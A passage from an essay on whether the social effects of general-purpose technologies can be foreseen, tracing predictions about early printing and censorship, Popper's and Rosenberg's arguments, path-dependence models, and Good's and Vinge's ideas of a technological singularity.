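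Bussi was right about prices but far too hopeful about the poorest, since the pupils at Thomas Platter's school still had no printed books a generation later. Della Fonte anticipated Eisenstein's 1979 argument about preservation by more than 450 years. Nobody can score Bernardino's hope as right or wrong, though there is no sign that it came true.

All these men knew they were living through a major change. Kelly says people notice a new order only after they have reached it, which may be true of language but is not true of printing.

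### Bad books and ignorant readers

Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar who copied manuscripts at a convent near Venice, asked the city's ruler in 1473 or 1474 to ban printing, and attacked it again in a poem about twenty years later. He complained that printers were drunken foreigners who would put scribes out of work and who filled books with errors in their hurry to sell. He warned that men who barely knew Italian would feel qualified to teach Latin from these books, and that cheap editions of love poetry would spread vice. Worst of all, in his view, ignorant people who owned a Bible in Italian would interpret it for themselves and stray from the faith.

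He was right about the errors, but they had already happened. Shortly before he wrote, a printer in Bologna had issued a very inaccurate edition of Ovid. Because it was the first, readers prized it and ignored a much better one published in Rome a few months later. The humanist Niccolò Perotti had complained in 1470 that books were so faulty that it would have been better never to print them. He proposed that the pope have editions of the classics checked before they went to press.

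Filippo's other warnings varied in accuracy. Scribes still found work decades later, and one of them, Zacharias Callierges, became a printer but went back to copying when his press failed. It is unclear whether printing made people more vicious. The warning about the Bible was the most accurate, because unauthorised interpretation became central to the Reformation. Lee does not separate what Filippo wrote in the 1470s from what he wrote in the 1490s, but both dates are well before Luther. However, Filippo predicted so many evils that one or two were likely to happen.

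### Censorship before Luther

The archbishop of Mainz, Berthold of Henneberg, shared this worry about lay readers. In March 1485 he forbade his subjects to translate any book into German, or to sell a translation, until scholars at the universities of Mainz or Erfurt had approved it. Offenders faced excommunication, a fine and the loss of their books. Along with its copy of the edict, Frankfurt's city council received a letter with orders to have one or two scholars examine every book on sale at the city's fair.

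In the edict, which Kawohl quotes at length, Berthold complained that vain or greedy men had abused the art of printing, and that translators had put sacred books into German for common people to handle. He argued that German lacked the words for theology, so such translations were bound to distort the meaning. He feared that Scripture might then fall into the hands of "ignorant and unlearned men and women", who could not tell the true sense from the false. He still called printing a divine art, and took some pride that it had begun in his own city.

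The translations already existed, but Berthold's fear about their readers was an impressive forecast. Thirty-two years before the Reformation, he warned that religious books in German would lead lay readers astray. However, he expected false doctrine to come from the uneducated and relied on universities to stop it. Luther received his master's degree in 1505 from the University of Erfurt, one of the two censors Berthold had chosen, and was a professor of theology when he attacked indulgences.

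Churchmen had seen similar trouble before, so Berthold did not need unusual insight. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* recounts that synods restricted Bible reading in everyday languages at Toulouse in 1229 and at Oxford in 1408. After the Council of Constance condemned the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus and had him burned, his followers fought a series of wars in the 1420s. In 1476 a shepherd named Hans Böhm preached near Würzburg against the clergy, taxes and class distinctions. He reportedly drew crowds of up to 40,000 before the authorities burned him too. Rudolf, who ruled Würzburg at the time, later had Berthold's edict printed and read from the pulpit. Anyone who knew this history could work out that cheap copies would help the next such preacher, so premises 2 and 3 both fail for printed heresy.

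Pope Sixtus IV gave the University of Cologne powers of censorship in 1479, and in 1487 Innocent VIII ordered bishops everywhere to examine books before publication. Hardly anyone obeyed, and only the archbishop of Cologne is known to have published the order. Alexander VI reissued it in 1501 for four German church provinces. He promised local authorities half of the fines to encourage them to enforce it, according to *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship*.

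In May 1515, Leo X finally obtained a rule on printing that the whole Church accepted. The Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books* praised printing for letting people own many books "at small expense", but it also reported complaints about printed errors in faith and morals, and a daily fear of worse scandals. It banned printing anything without a signed licence, which the examiner had to issue free and without delay. A printer who disobeyed would have his books burned, lose the right to print for a year and pay a hundred ducats towards St Peter's in Rome, which was also funded by the indulgences that Luther attacked two years later.

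Censorship is not always evidence of foresight, because a ruler may only be reacting to books that already annoy him. Leo was mostly reacting, though he also had some fear for the future. Berthold was partly reacting too, but his edict is better evidence of foresight because he set out how the books would lead readers astray.

The remedy failed in both cases. Bridwell Library's *The Council of Trent on Suspected and Pernicious Books* quotes the bishops at Trent complaining in 1562 that suspect books had "increased beyond measure". This failure makes the original warnings easier to judge, because if the censors had succeeded, heresy would not have spread in print, and historians might now think that Berthold had worried about nothing.

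### Trithemius and the limits of paper

Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of a German Benedictine monastery, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 to persuade monks to go on copying books by hand, and had it printed in 1494. Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, calls him one of the most vigorous advocates of the press in his time, despite his reputation as an enemy of progress. Trithemius used printed books to enlarge his abbey's library, and printers issued thirty editions of his own works before 1501.

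Trithemius made several predictions specific enough to check, which *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* gives in translation. He thought writing on parchment would last a thousand years, but a paper book would last two hundred at most. This was a reasonable guess, since he knew of parchments more than seven hundred years old and had no comparable record for paper. But he was wrong about paper, because many paper books from his lifetime survive after more than five hundred years.

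He also predicted that some works worth having would never be printed, and that no one would be able to find and buy every printed book. Both predictions were correct. By 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gesner had published a universal catalogue to help readers find books among the growing number of titles.

### From Luther to Bacon

Luther is the best-known witness to print's surprising effects. Printers soon issued his 1517 theses in Latin and German, and in letters of March and April 1518 he claimed to regret how widely they had spread. The historian Michael Mullett leaves open whether Luther meant it.

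There are reasons to doubt Luther's denial that he had wanted a large audience. In February, before he wrote those letters, he had published a sermon on indulgences that became a best-seller. He was also in danger, which gave him good reason to make that denial. Later that year, he complained in *Letter to Pope Leo X, Accompanying the "Resolutions" to the XCV Theses* that people were accusing him of heresy and calling him "six hundred other names of ignominy".

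Even if he was sincere, he was surprised only by how far one text had spread. Filippo and Berthold had already foreseen that printed religious books would reach ordinary readers and cause trouble. It is much harder to predict which book will cause trouble, or when.

Many Protestants later concluded that printing was part of God's plan. In Eisenstein's account, they took it as a sign that the Antichrist, whether the pope or the Ottoman sultan, would soon fall and that the world was about to end, rather than as the start of an ever-growing knowledge industry. John Foxe, who wrote the *Book of Martyrs*, saw the press as God's instrument. He knew the trade well, having worked for four years as a proofreader in a Basel printing shop while in exile from England. But the papacy survived and the world did not end. The forecast depended on theology, so knowledge of printing did little to improve it.

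In 1620 the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon gave the most famous verdict on printing, naming it with gunpowder and the compass as three inventions that had "changed the appearance of the whole world". He was describing the effects of 170 years of printing, not predicting future ones. Writers had already been ranking the press with newly discovered lands and stars for much of the previous century. Yet some important effects of printing were only beginning. Europe's first printed weekly newspaper was fifteen years old, and the first scientific journals were forty-five years away.

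### Which effects did anyone predict?

Copyright is an example of an effect that grew out of decisions people made for other reasons. In 1469 Venice gave a German printer, Johannes of Speyer, a five-year monopoly on all printing in its territory. *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469* (Kostylo, 2008) describes this as the first known grant of its kind by a European government. Rudolf's breviary of 1479 contained the first exclusive right to print a particular book in the German Empire. In 1486 the historian Marcantonio Sabellico, who despised printers as much as Filippo did, obtained a printing privilege himself (listed in the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright).

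These grants protected the business of printing in one place for a short time. The University of Bern's *Media change* explains that they did not make the text anyone's property. An English statute of 1710 was the first to give authors a general right to control the printing of their work.

The table compares copyright with other effects of printing. "None known" means no prediction has turned up in the writings of the people usually cited as witnesses to the period.

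| Effect | When it appeared | Had anyone predicted it? | What people had to invent or decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper books | By about 1470 | Bussi welcomed it as it began | Little beyond the press, metal type and cheaper paper |
| The same error in every copy | By about 1470 | Perotti and Filippo complained of it as it happened | Nothing more |
| Uniform service books | From the late 1470s | Yes, Nicholas of Cusa | Each bishop had to approve a standard text |
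| More books than anyone could collect | By about 1500 | Yes, Trithemius in 1492 | Nothing more, though readers then needed catalogues |
| Heresy in print | On a large scale from 1517 | Yes, Filippo and Berthold | Short, cheap works in everyday language |
| Lasting religious division | From the 1520s; the Empire accepted it in law in 1555 | Only in part: Berthold foresaw false doctrine, not permanent rival churches | Cities and princes had to adopt Protestantism and defend it |
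| Copyright | Printers' privileges from 1469, authors' rights from 1710 | None known | Governments had to recognise rights in a text |
| Newspapers | 1605, in Strasbourg | None known | Regular posts, paying subscribers and official permission |
| Scientific journals | 1665, in Paris and London | None known | Editors, and networks of scholars willing to publish their findings |

Premise 2 is false as a general statement about printing. People quickly recognised its direct effects, and they foresaw printed heresy early enough to pass laws against it. The number of correct entries overstates their foresight, though, because Bussi and Perotti were describing what they could already see. Berthold and Trithemius deserve more credit because they were looking ahead.

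Religious division is a borderline case. Berthold understood how print could spread false doctrine, but he does not seem to have imagined that whole territories would leave the Church for good. Protestants who expected the pope to fall overestimated the harm to the Church. Premise 2 may well be true for the last three effects. All three required people to create new institutions, and no one could have predicted which ones just from knowing how a press worked.

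### What silence in the sources can prove

The lack of known forecasts doesn't show that printing's effects were unforeseeable, because few people in this period tried to forecast social change at all. Bussi praised printing in dedications to the books that printers were selling, Berthold was making law, and Trithemius wanted his monks to keep working. Anyone who expected the world to end soon also had little reason to think about printing's long-term effects.

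Much of what people wrote has disappeared. The printed order about taxes that Rudolf sent his clergy in 1481 survives in a single copy, as does the German version of the papal bull of 1456. If official documents printed in quantity could almost vanish, a private letter containing a clever guess was unlikely to survive. The surviving record also favours people who liked the press. Eisenstein points out that its opponents were at a disadvantage because its supporters controlled the best means of publicity. Filippo left some of his complaints in manuscript, and a scholar has identified three previously unknown texts in his handwriting.

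A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that nobody could have foreseen newspapers. Historians are then certain to find no genuine prediction of them. Now suppose instead that a well-informed person could have foreseen them, but there was only a one in five chance that anyone would write the idea down, and a one in two chance that the text would survive and come to light. The chance that historians have such a prediction is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the chance of silence is 0.9. For someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, silence changes the probability that newspapers were unforeseeable from 50 per cent to

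1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53 per cent.

The inputs are invented, but the result stays close to 50 per cent whenever a prediction was unlikely to reach us. If a prediction had a 90 per cent chance of reaching us, finding none would raise the result to about 91 per cent.

A better test of premise 3 is what an observer around 1500 already knew. By then, some parts of a newspaper were familiar. During a feud over an inheritance, Rudolf had sent messengers to nearby cities with printed sheets giving his side, and told them to read the sheets aloud and then post them in public. Merchants exchanged news in letters carried by couriers. An observer might have imagined someone printing such news every week and selling it, but would also have had to guess that rulers would allow it and that enough readers would pay.

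## Why might a general-purpose technology make the future unforeseeable?

To predict newspapers in 1500, a forecaster would have had to guess at new institutions as well as understand the press. Premise 4 attributes such difficulties to the kind of technology. Being general-purpose cannot be enough to cause them, because the laser is also general-purpose and caused no great upheaval. A defender of the premise therefore has to explain what would make forecasts fail. The most likely obstacles are knowledge that nobody has yet, later inventions that the first one needs, small accidents with large effects, and the reactions of governments, churches and firms.

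### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that history is unpredictable in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its next stages. Marx was a leading example, since he thought capitalism would give way to socialism as surely as a seed grows into a plant. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, reproduces Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

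1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the main aim of historicism is misguided, and historicism collapses.

Step 1 is hard to deny. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known how much people would later learn about growing food.

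Popper's short defence of step 2 is that if human knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a conversation in the Stone Age. One speaker predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. The other asks what a wheel is, and the first describes its parts and how they fit together. By the time he has finished, he has invented the wheel himself, so its invention is no longer a future event that he can predict.

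Popper admitted that his short defence was not a logical proof, but said he had developed one elsewhere. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he describes it as a proof that no "scientific predictor", whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

Even if Popper's proof is sound, it applies only to predictors who try to predict their own future knowledge. Outsiders who already have that knowledge can forecast what will happen when others acquire it. Ottoman officials in 1729, for example, could have learned about the effects of printing from nearly three centuries of its use in Europe. Popper's argument is therefore strongest for the first society to adopt a technology.

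The argument also doesn't rule out predicting that a discovery will come, even though nobody can state its content before someone makes it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of television, which some people predicted at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a television set.

Forecasters can sometimes predict totals and trends without knowing the details. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Such forecasts are safest when new discoveries matter little or arrive at a steady rate, and Malthus's failure shows how badly they can go wrong otherwise. Forecasters can also predict that some things won't happen. For example, an engineer can be very confident that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, unless physicists are badly mistaken about energy.

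Popper accepted much of this. He wrote that he had refuted the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions, such as, in McDonough's example, how a particular tax cut will affect growth over the following year. Some of Popper's admirers have overstated his argument. The journalist Samuel Brittan, quoted by the publisher of Popper's book, wrote that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

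Mises Wire also disputes step 2 directly. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but do not know now. This definition implies that nobody has such knowledge today, but not that anyone ever will. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains a question the students can't answer.

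This criticism is correct, but it refutes only Popper's claim to have shown that history is unpredictable "for strictly logical reasons". It makes little practical difference, because people have made unexpected discoveries for centuries and, as the article accepts, will probably go on doing so.

Another objection in the same article is stronger. Even if nobody can know all the important facts about the future, somebody might know one of them, such as that capitalism will end. Popper's step 3 follows from step 2 only if "the future course of history" means nearly all of it. A single forecast may still succeed if the event it predicts depends little on what people have yet to learn.

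Printed heresy did not depend on any scientific discovery. Newspapers and copyright did require new ideas, so MacIntyre's point partly applies to them. Anyone who described a weekly printed newspaper in 1500 would have had the idea of one, but the idea alone would not have produced any subscribers, so they would still have been predicting something in the future. A technology's social effects differ from the invention of the wheel in this way, and they make up most of the consequences that matter in a soft singularity.

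Popper's argument does not single out general-purpose technologies either. It applies just as well to antibiotics, which have far fewer uses than electricity.

### Inventions that depend on later inventions

The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, collected cases in which people knew that an invention worked but misjudged what it was for. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected steamship companies, navies and newspapers to use it for private messages where nobody could lay a wire. He did not think of broadcasting. The only regular use that a future leader of the radio industry could think of for public broadcasts was Sunday sermons. The New York Times reported the invention of the transistor in a column of radio news and suggested only that it might improve hearing aids.

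Some of these mistakes were more reasonable than they look. In 1949, Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, did not believe that computers would have a large market. One of the first electronic computers had 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room more than 100 feet long and was bound to be unreliable. Few customers would have wanted such a machine. Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

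The laser's value in communications depended on another invention, optical fibre. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. They would have been right if nobody had improved optical fibre, which existed only in a crude form when the first lasers appeared. In 1966, the best transatlantic cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, which depended on lasers, could carry 40,000 in 1988. To value the laser correctly, the lawyers would have had to foresee better fibre and think of combining it with the laser.

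The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. A set of n techniques contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 techniques give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950. The number of groups of three rises from 120 to 161,700. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this kind of arithmetic, treating new ideas as combinations of old ones.

Suppose inventors can test 50 pairs of techniques a year. They can test every pair from 10 techniques within a year, but testing every pair from 100 techniques will take them 99 years. In the larger case, a forecaster has to guess which pairs they will try first as well as which will work.

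This is the best argument for premise 4, because it gives general-purpose technologies a special role. If there are 100 trades, each with 10 techniques of its own, a new tool useful only to watchmakers forms 10 new pairs, one with each watchmaking technique. A new source of power useful to every trade forms 1,000 new pairs.

The difficulty is smaller than these numbers suggest, however. Most pairs are worthless, and nobody needs to consider them all. Some forecasts are also possible despite a large number of possibilities. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without listing all the possible games. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that cheap power will make factories more productive without knowing which machines their owners will buy.

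Electricity shows how slowly the necessary complements can appear. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990), which compares electricity with computing, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, when generating stations had been running in New York and London for almost two decades. The share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. By 1929, 45 years after electric motors were first used in a factory, it was about 78 per cent (Devine 1983).

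*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that owners had little reason to scrap steam- and water-powered factories that still worked. It adds that many owners at first replaced the steam engine but kept the central system for distributing power, so they gained few of the benefits of electricity. History News Network explains that steam-powered factories often had several floors built around a single engine, so a firm that wanted to use separate motors well often had to redesign the whole building. Rosenberg adds that managers spent decades learning how to arrange the work. The early adopters were mainly new industries, which had no old factories to replace.

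The delay did not make the change unforeseeable. David also reports that by 1900 farsighted engineers had predicted that electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. The evidence of the time supported them, although hardly any of the transformation had happened yet. Their forecast was less detailed than a prediction of Ford's assembly line or the suburb, but they did foresee a broad social effect.

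The spread of electric motors was also fairly regular once it was under way. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve, in which the odds (the share of power from electric motors divided by the share from everything else) grow by a constant percentage each year.

If the share was 5 per cent in 1899 and 50 per cent in 1919, the odds rose from 1/19 to 1, a factor of 19 in twenty years. In the next ten years they should rise by the square root of 19, or about 4.4. The forecast for 1929 is then

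4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 1) ≈ 81 per cent,

which is close to Devine's figure of 78. The inputs are rounded, and it is easier to choose the right curve once the result is known. Even so, someone in 1919 could probably have forecast how many motors factories would use more accurately than what managers would do with them.

Knowing about complementary inventions can improve a forecast. David compared computers with electricity because computers seemed to be everywhere in 1990 except in the productivity figures. In 1996, Rosenberg argued from the same history that the great economic benefits of computers might still lie ahead, and the figures soon supported him. Some sceptics doubted that the spread of electricity and of computers had much in common, and David offered further evidence against them in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. One success doesn't prove that the comparison is right,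 but the long delay was a reason to be patient rather than give up forecasting.

Rosenberg himself is more pessimistic. He thinks "ignorance" may be a better word than "uncertainty" for what people know about the eventual uses of a new technology. Someone rolling a die doesn't know the result but knows the six possibilities and their chances. The first users of the laser could not list its possible uses, let alone give odds for each.

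His evidence supports this only in part. He calls it anecdotal, and says that he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. His examples show that experts can be seriously wrong about important inventions, but not how often they are. They are also largely cases of what individuals failed to see. For example, in 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee's estimate was almost forty times too high, but other engineers were about to prove it wrong, so the turbine's success could have been foreseen.

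Inventors may not be the best judges of what other people will want from their machines. Marconi did not foresee radio broadcasting, but David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little education, imagined a device that would bring news and music into every household.

Rosenberg also found that people tend to see a new technology as a supplement to an old one. They expected early railways to feed the canals, and Alexander Graham Bell's patent for the telephone was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". A forecaster who knows about this habit can partly correct for it by asking what a new machine might do besides supplementing the old one.

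The inventors of the steam engine wanted to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded it as only a pump. Over the following century and a half, engineers improved it until it could drive textile mills, trains, ships and finally electrical generators. Each use depended on earlier improvements to the engine and on new machinery for it to drive. An early mining engineer might have imagined one or two of these uses, but probably no evidence could have led him to predict the whole series. Complementary inventions may therefore make a technology's distant effects unforeseeable even when people can foresee nearer ones.

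### Small causes with large effects

In an 1873 essay, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", at which influences too small to take into account can have very important results. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples, including a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Maxwell wrote that prediction becomes impossible at a point such as a watershed, where a tiny deviation can determine which valley a person goes down into.

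Maxwell's use of the word is 85 years older than Ulam's "essential singularity" and does not concern accelerating progress. His argument is consistent with the rule that the same causes always have the same effects. But if exactly the same circumstances never recur, that rule is of little help to someone who cannot measure them precisely enough.

Maxwell's problem differs from Popper's because sensitivity to small causes may stop a forecaster from choosing between outcomes without stopping anyone from describing them. The traveller on the watershed can see both valleys, but he does not know which one he will end up in. Similarly, nobody in 1517 could have been certain whether the Church would burn Luther, but anyone who remembered Jan Hus could have named that as one possible outcome and a lasting revolt by Luther's followers as another.

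In markets, small differences can grow because success attracts more success. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied this kind of path dependence in the adoption of new technologies. Suppose two types of machine are equally good, but one happens to sell better at first. More mechanics will learn to repair it, which gives the next customer a reason to choose it as well. The final result can then depend on a few early sales. For the same reason, a worse machine may beat a better one if it gets an early lead.

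An urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how this affects forecasts. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes the next one more likely, just as each sale of a machine makes the next sale more likely.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore

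1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

The chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after n draws, every possible number of reds from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). As the draws go on, the share of red balls settles to a fixed value. At the start, that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so even a forecaster who understands the process perfectly cannot usefully predict it.

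This changes quickly. Suppose that 15 of the first 20 draws are red, so the urn now contains 16 red balls and 6 black ones. The probabilities for the long-run share of red then follow a curve that mathematicians call a beta distribution, Beta(16, 6). Its mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the likely values spread around the mean) are

mean = 16 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.73

standard deviation = √[(16 × 6) ÷ (22² × 23)] ≈ 0.09

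At the start, the standard deviation was 0.29. The chance that red will end up with more than half the balls has risen from 50 per cent to about 99 per cent.

| What the forecaster has seen | Expected long-run share of red | Standard deviation | Chance that red ends up in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 20 draws, 15 of them red | 0.73 | 0.09 | About 99% |

An outcome may therefore be unforeseeable at first and easy to forecast soon afterwards, even though the process hasn't changed. Premise 5 is about forecasts that reach beyond the spread of a new technology, but if the technology behaves like the urn, forecasters may only need to wait until the first part of that spread is over. The religious map of Germany may be an example. Nobody could have predicted it in 1517, but a forecaster in 1555, when the Empire accepted the division in law, had much more evidence.

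The model is useful only where success attracts more success. If the person at the urn instead adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn each time, the share of red tends towards one half, whatever happens in the first few draws. A popular restaurant can work like this, because some customers go elsewhere when the queue is long. A historian who attributes an outcome to an early accident therefore has to show that something made the accident's effects grow.

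*Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989) describes the move from one technological regime to the next as contingent and path-dependent. That may be true of the route and the timing, but a few accidents in the 1880s probably could not have kept most factories on steam for good, because separate electric motors had such large advantages once managers learned to use them. Path dependence is likely to matter most when the alternatives are about equally good.

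Real technologies also differ from the urn, where the forecaster knows that every ball will be red or black. Somebody can invent a new alternative, like a blue ball turning up after the shares of red and black have begun to settle, and then even a reliable forecast can fail. Communication satellites, for example, seemed to have excellent prospects until fibre optics became a strong competitor in the 1980s, which Rosenberg says nobody expected.

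Sensitivity to small causes gives premise 4 little support because, as Maxwell's examples show, it affects forest fires and wars as well as inventions. A general-purpose technology may create more occasions for it by starting competitions in many trades at once, but the effects of the accidents that decide them can cancel out. If a hundred separate trades each choose by accident between the same two equally good machines, nobody can predict the winner in any one trade, but about half the trades will probably choose each machine. The accidents would upset a forecast for the whole economy only if they influenced one another or affected something every trade depends on.

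### Reactions, including reactions to forecasts

A new technology also provokes reactions from people who stand to gain or lose by it. Makers of older products often respond by improving them. Rosenberg points out that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after iron-hulled ships and better steam engines appeared. New hulls made sailing ships faster, and new machinery cut their crews by two-thirds. Gas lamps also improved the most soon after the electric light bulb appeared.

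Rosenberg admits that the timing may be a coincidence in each case. If competition did cause the improvements, a forecast based on the old product's performance would have predicted its replacement too early. Steamships still displaced sailing ships by the beginning of the twentieth century, so the improvements affected when this happened more than whether it did.

Governments and churches can respond to a new technology by banning it, licensing it, paying for it or using it themselves. The Catholic Church tried several of these with printing. A forecaster could not have predicted from the press itself which response each ruler would choose. The history of earlier heresies was a better guide, since political reactions are not random, though they are hard to predict in detail.

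Forecasting is also harder when people react to the forecast. Marx predicted that the conflict between workers and owners would destroy capitalism. McDonough argues that by publishing this theory, Marx showed capitalists how to prevent the revolution, since they could read about the weaknesses of their system and correct them. This is plausible, but employers and governments had other reasons to improve workers' lives, including pressure from the workers, so it is hard to tell how much difference Marx's writing made.

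People can also help make their own predictions come true. Sarnoff's vision of radio came true partly through the work of RCA, the company he led, so it is hard to say how much of his success was foresight and how much was management.

Reactions do not always make an accurate public forecast impossible. Suppose a radio station announces each morning what percentage of drivers will take a certain bridge. If it announces a high figure, some drivers will choose another route. Let x be the percentage announced and y the percentage who actually take the bridge, and suppose that

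y = 80 − x/2.

If the station announces 80 per cent, only 40 per cent of drivers take the bridge and the forecast is wrong. But the station can find a figure that stays right after drivers hear it. Setting y equal to x gives x = 80 − x/2, so x is about 53. If the station announces 53 per cent, about 53 per cent of drivers take the bridge.

This method fails if people react too abruptly. Suppose that 90 per cent of drivers take the bridge whenever the station announces a figure below 50, and only 10 per cent do so otherwise. No figure it announces can then be correct. If the station announces 90, the result is 10, and if it announces 10, the result is 90. The station can still make an accurate forecast if it keeps it secret, but this would not help the drivers.

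The station can find the right figure because it forecasts every day and can learn how drivers respond. When Berthold of Henneberg issued his edict on German books, he could not know how many people would obey it, and he had only one chance to find out. Most forecasts about a new technology's effects on society would have the same problem, since each concerns a change that happens once.

Even so, the strength of the reaction depends more on whom a technology threatens than on how many uses it has. The laser has many uses, but it gave few powerful people a reason to resist it. The press did only one job, yet it brought attacks on the pope to towns where the Church had the authority and a strong motive to respond.

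## How does a hard singularity differ from a soft one?

Printers, popes and factory owners were hard to predict, but they were no cleverer than the people who might have tried to predict them. In a hard singularity, forecasters would also have to predict what minds more capable than their own would do. This claim combines two arguments. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines cleverer than people would design still cleverer machines, and in 1993 Vernor Vinge argued that people could not foresee what would happen after that.

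### Good's intelligence explosion

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines, which he defined as machines that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

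This argument is a reason to expect repeated improvements, but it does not settle how fast they would come. Suppose a machine needs one month to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and then works 1 per cent faster. If the next improvement is equally hard, it takes 1/1.01 months, and the one after that takes 1/1.01² months. The total time for any number of improvements is then less than

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months.

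The machine would therefore become as intelligent as physics allows in under eight and a half years. But if each improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the one before, every step takes a month and the machine improves at a steady rate. If each is 2 per cent harder, progress slows.

Robin Hanson thinks improvements do get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. In his comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he noted that computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up the rate at which chips improved, because designing chips had become harder too. This doesn't show that machines would run into the same difficulty, but Good's argument is incomplete without a reason to think they wouldn't.

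Even a real intelligence explosion could be predictable. A nuclear bomb goes off too quickly for anyone to follow, yet its designers can estimate its power in advance.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear: in a computer, in a large network and its users, in people closely linked to computers, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. He said he would be surprised if any of these happened before 2005 or if none had happened by 2030.

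He expected rapid change afterwards because of how minds solve problems. Natural selection tests solutions through whether animals live or die. People can test them in their imagination, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such tests faster still would create a world as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

Vinge called this a singularity because "our models must be discarded" at that point. His evidence was that science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt they faced "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty may suggest that the future is hard to imagine, but novelists need believable characters and plots, which forecasters don't need.

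Vinge's distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind is more useful. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks like a person but faster. If it ran a million times faster, it would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day, so nobody could keep up, though a person could presumably understand any part of it. A "strongly superhuman" mind would also think in a better way. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Only a strongly superhuman mind gives much reason to think the future would be incomprehensible.

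Vinge made both stronger and weaker versions of the claim. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), he said that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. When the 1998 commenters attacked this, he retreated to the weaker claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He still found the stronger version intuitive, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it.

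### Is printing the right comparison?

In slides for a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) listed the printing press, agriculture and fire as possible analogies for the singularity, then suggested that the closest was perhaps the rise of humankind among the animals.

The slides include no explanation, but Vinge had given one in 1993. He thought von Neumann had been talking about "normal progress", whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

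Vinge went further in an interview recorded in 2008 and published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). He said that progress too fast for people to understand probably would not happen unless people made or became something smarter than human. He also said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

None of this contradicts Kelly or Shalizi. Vinge denied that normal progress would become impossible to understand, while a soft singularity requires only that people could not have foreseen its consequences.

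His analogy with animals also has a weakness. Over the years he compared people after the singularity to goldfish, rabbits, robins, dogs and chimpanzees, which differ greatly in how much they understand of human life. A dog, for example, knows when its owner is about to take it for a walk. The conclusion therefore depends on which animal he picks, and the analogy provides no basis for choosing one.

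The table compares a soft singularity with the two forms of the hard one.

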